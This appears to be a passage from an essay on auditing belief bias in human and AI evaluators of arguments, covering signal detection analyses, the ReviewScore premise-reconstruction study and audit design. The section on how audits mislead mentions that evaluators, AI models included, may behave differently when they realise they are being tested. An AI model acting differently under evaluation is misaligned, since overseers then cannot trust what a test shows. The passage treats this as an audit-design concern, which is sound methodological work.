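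Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017), in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, tried to separate these last two explanations by showing 40 people only believable conclusions and 39 others only unbelievable ones. They reasoned that if believable arguments only seemed stronger, each group would set its threshold to suit the arguments it saw, and the groups would no longer differ in how often they accepted arguments. But the difference remained. People accepted 58% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions and 34% of those with unbelievable ones. Stephens and colleagues therefore favoured the explanation that believability changes the threshold, and titled the journal version *Belief bias is response bias*. However, their reasoning assumes that people adjust their thresholds to the arguments they see. Someone with a fixed idea of how strong a valid argument should seem would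 give the same results under either explanation.

Their data also show that the simple formula can mislead. It gives a sensitivity of 0.71 for believable conclusions and 1.09 for unbelievable ones when applied to the acceptance rates of those two groups. But their full model, which also used the confidence ratings, showed no difference in sensitivity. An auditor should therefore collect confidence ratings too. An AI evaluator can score each argument, and the auditor can apply several cut-offs to the scores to simulate stricter or looser verdicts.

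The pooled analysis by Trippas and colleagues supports Dube and colleagues on the average case, with a Bayes factor of about 7 in favour of virtually no difference in sensitivity. That is substantial but not overwhelming evidence. But Rotello and Heit mention a 2013 study in which belief affected accuracy as well as the threshold when people of higher cognitive ability judged complex syllogisms with no time limit. Those conditions resemble a referee reading a paper, so the average result for students may not apply to peer review.

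Whether belief changes an evaluator's threshold or its sensitivity matters because a biased threshold is easier to correct. An editor could tell reviewers to demand more from arguments they agree with, or raise the score those arguments need. If the invented evaluator's true sensitivity is 1.43 throughout, applying its stricter threshold to believed conclusions would bring the likelihood ratio up to 5. If belief lowers its sensitivity to 0.88, the same change would bring the ratio only to about 2.7, and the evaluator would reject half the good arguments. In that case, the editor would do better to get more information, for example from a critic who looks for specific faults or a reviewer who doubts the conclusion.

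An audit with 50 arguments per cell is too small to decide between these. If the verdicts are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity runs from −0.3 to 1.4, so there may be no difference. The auditor would need about 250 arguments per cell, or 1,000 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. Even the small audit clearly shows the change in response bias and the difference in likelihood ratios, which have intervals of 1.1 to 1.6 for believed conclusions and 2.3 to 11 for doubted ones. An editor who only wants to know how far to trust a yes can use those ratios without resolving the question about sensitivity.

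### One premise at a time

An evaluator who likes a conclusion may find it harder to accept a bad argument for it when the argument is broken into separate claims. The flawed school study depends on an unstated premise, that nothing else about the schools that opened later would have raised their grades. An evaluator could easily accept the whole study without thinking of this, but even one who favors later starts might hesitate to accept the premise if asked about it alone.

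*ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on referees' criticisms of machine learning papers. An AI model reconstructs the argument behind a criticism by listing its premises, including the unstated ones, and translating them into formal logic. A separate program then checks whether the premises imply the conclusion, and if they don't, the model tries again. The model also checks that the reconstruction is faithful to the referee's meaning. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, every reconstruction was logically valid, and people rated the reconstructions 4.5 out of 5 on average for faithfulness.

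Fifteen graduate students then rated the truth of 1,748 premises from 422 arguments, as well as each criticism as a whole. The table shows how closely four AI models agreed with the students (1 is perfect agreement). The last column combines the premise ratings into a score for the whole argument.

| Model | Whole criticism | Separate premises | Premises combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
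| GPT-5 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

Agreement was about two to three times as high for separate premises as for whole criticisms, but still modest. The students had often disagreed about whole criticisms that mixed true and false premises, because each weighed the premises differently. The study shows that smaller questions get more consistent answers. It does not show that they reduce the influence of belief, because Ryu and colleagues did not record what anyone believed beforehand.

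The method takes a lot of time. The students spent 244 hours on 40 papers, or about six hours a paper, just checking the reviews. Small errors in judging premises also compound. The arguments had about four premises each. If one rejected premise is enough to reject an argument, a checker who passes 95% of true premises will pass only about 81% of arguments whose premises are all true.

A more serious problem is that the reconstruction repairs the argument. A solver can't derive the conclusion if a step is missing, so the model adds a premise to fill the gap. This exposes the gap if somebody examines the new premise, but hides it if everyone treats that premise as obvious. One of Ryu and colleagues' scoring methods gave trivial premises no weight, and people and models did not fully agree on which premises were trivial. The AI markers that supplied a pupil's missing subtraction made a similar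 mistake. An auditor should therefore mark which premises the author stated and which the model added. It may also help to show the premises without the conclusion, when the evaluator can't guess it.

### Writing a bad argument for a conclusion one accepts

Another test is to ask evaluators to write the most persuasive flawed argument they can for something they believe, and then say where it fails. Someone who is sure that starting school later improves grades might cite better grades at schools that volunteered to start later, then explain that those schools may differ from others in ways that also affect grades. An evaluator who can't do this, or who insists that every argument for the conclusion is good, may not be separating the argument from the conclusion.

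The exercise takes little effort. If other believers accept the flawed argument, the auditor can add it to the audit. Its flaw will probably be harder to spot than one an AI model planted by changing a few words.

There seems to be little direct evidence on how well this exercise predicts careful reviewing. Lord and colleagues' follow-up experiment, in which imagining the opposite result removed the bias, suggests that people can separate a method from its result when prompted, but they may not do so unprompted. A skilled writer could also do well on the exercise and then skim the next paper, and a careful reader may be bad at inventing arguments. The exercise is more useful as practice or as a source of test material than for certifying reviewers.

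### How an audit can mislead

Evaluators may behave differently if they realise they are being tested. A referee who suspects a planted fault will read more closely, and AI models find more errors when told to look for them. So the auditor should use the evaluator's normal instructions and mix the test arguments in with real work. Testing human referees this way involves some deception and takes up their time, so a journal should get their general consent in advance and keep the test papers out of real publication decisions.

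Even if an evaluator never notices the test, it may do better or worse on real papers than it did on the test. Dycke and Gurevych acknowledge that constructed errors probably differ from the ones researchers make. They argue that a reviewer who ignores planted faults will ignore real ones too, but that catching planted faults is much weaker evidence of catching real ones. The first claim is a little too strong, since some planted faults are trivial and a reviewer may sensibly ignore them. Using real mistakes that were later corrected would help, but the corrections may be in an AI model's training data.

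In some fields, people don't agree on which arguments are good. In Ryu and colleagues' study, students reached a median agreement of only 0.49 after rechecking their ratings. For criticisms with no supporting reasons, 36% of the disagreements between people and models arose because the criticism depended on values or gave too little information to judge. If the people who label the arguments share the evaluator's beliefs, they may label a flawed argument good for the same reason the evaluator accepts it, and the audit will show no bias.

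The auditor can have people from both sides of a dispute label the arguments and keep only those on which they agree. The audit will then mostly test the evaluator on clearer cases and provide little information about how it handles the arguments that divide the field. Some wrong labels will probably remain. If 5 of 50 arguments labeled flawed are actually good, a perfect evaluator will accept those five and appear to have a likelihood ratio of 10.

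Rewarding evaluators only for the faults they find also favors those that reject everything. At one point for each flawed argument rejected, the evaluator in the worked audit would score 59 out of 100, and one that rejected everything would score 100. Deducting a point for each good argument rejected would lower those scores to 35 and 0. Of the 35 points, 24 come from arguments for conclusions the evaluator doubted and 11 from arguments for conclusions it believed, so the auditor should report the two scores separately.
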